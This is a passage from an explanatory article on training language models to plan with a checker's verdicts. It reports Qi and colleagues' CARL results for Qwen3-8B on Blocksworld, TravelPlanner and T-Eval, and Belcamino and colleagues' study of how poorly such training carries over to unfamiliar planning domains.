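They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately on 100 Blocksworld problems, 45 requests from TravelPlanner and 128 from T-Eval, a test of planning with software tools. The last three rows of the table show how the trained models did on tests they had not been trained for.

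| Test | Training tasks | Before training | Verdict only | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Blocksworld | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| TravelPlanner | TravelPlanner | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| T-Eval (F1 score) | T-Eval | 84.2 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| ALFWorld | Blocksworld | 21.9% | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Blocksworld | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| TripCraft (harder travel planning) | TravelPlanner | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

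On the familiar tasks, most of the improvement came from the checker's verdict. The extra reward added 17 correct plans out of 500 in Blocksworld and 20 out of 180 in TravelPlanner. The trained small model did much better on TravelPlanner than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which scored 12.2% without such training. In Blocksworld, however, DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.2%.

A system with an external solver was still more accurate. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier system that combined GPT-4 with an SMT solver and passed 93.3% of TravelPlanner's tests, even though it also had to gather the travel information. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4, the score fell to 66.7%. The solver system averaged 245 seconds per request, compared with 10 for the trained model.

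An imperfect checker can weaken training as well as limit the benefit of repeated attempts. When Qi and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts in Blocksworld, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 66.4% for training on the verdict alone and from 77.2% to 74.4% for CARL.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

The gains mostly disappeared on unfamiliar tests. Training on Blocksworld with the verdict alone made the model slightly worse in ALFWorld, and CARL brought it back to about its original level. Transfer was clearest between the two travel tests. The share of TripCraft plans that met every requirement stated in the request rose from 14.8% before training to 25.7% with CARL, but the plans usually failed other requirements.

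In January 2026, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues found a sharper divide between familiar and unseen domains (*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*). They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, on up to 40,000 problems from ten PDDL domains. After three passes through examples with plans written by a symbolic planner, it solved 82.9% of new problems from the same domains. A second version, trained with one pass through the examples and one pass using a checker's verdicts, solved 78.1%. Neither version solved any of the 500 problems from two domains it had not seen.

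On those problems, the models usually wrote valid commands and seldom broke a precondition, but they took aimless or repetitive steps and didn't reach the goal. They had evidently learned something about which steps can be executed, and this carried over to new domains, but they had not learned how to choose useful steps.

Changes that left the problems logically the same also hurt performance. When Belcamino and colleagues trained and tested a version of the model with arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful names, it solved 71.4% of problems from the familiar domains. In the Maintenance domain, which was one of these, success fell from 98% to 0%. Removing brackets and step numbers from the plans lowered the overall score to 72.2% and the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%. Training with the checker's verdict raised the Blocksworld score to 92% in this shorter format, so such training can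 correct some habits that a model picks up from copying examples.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and ten domains may be too few to teach general planning. Qi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks, so neither study shows how well this kind of training would transfer in a much larger model.
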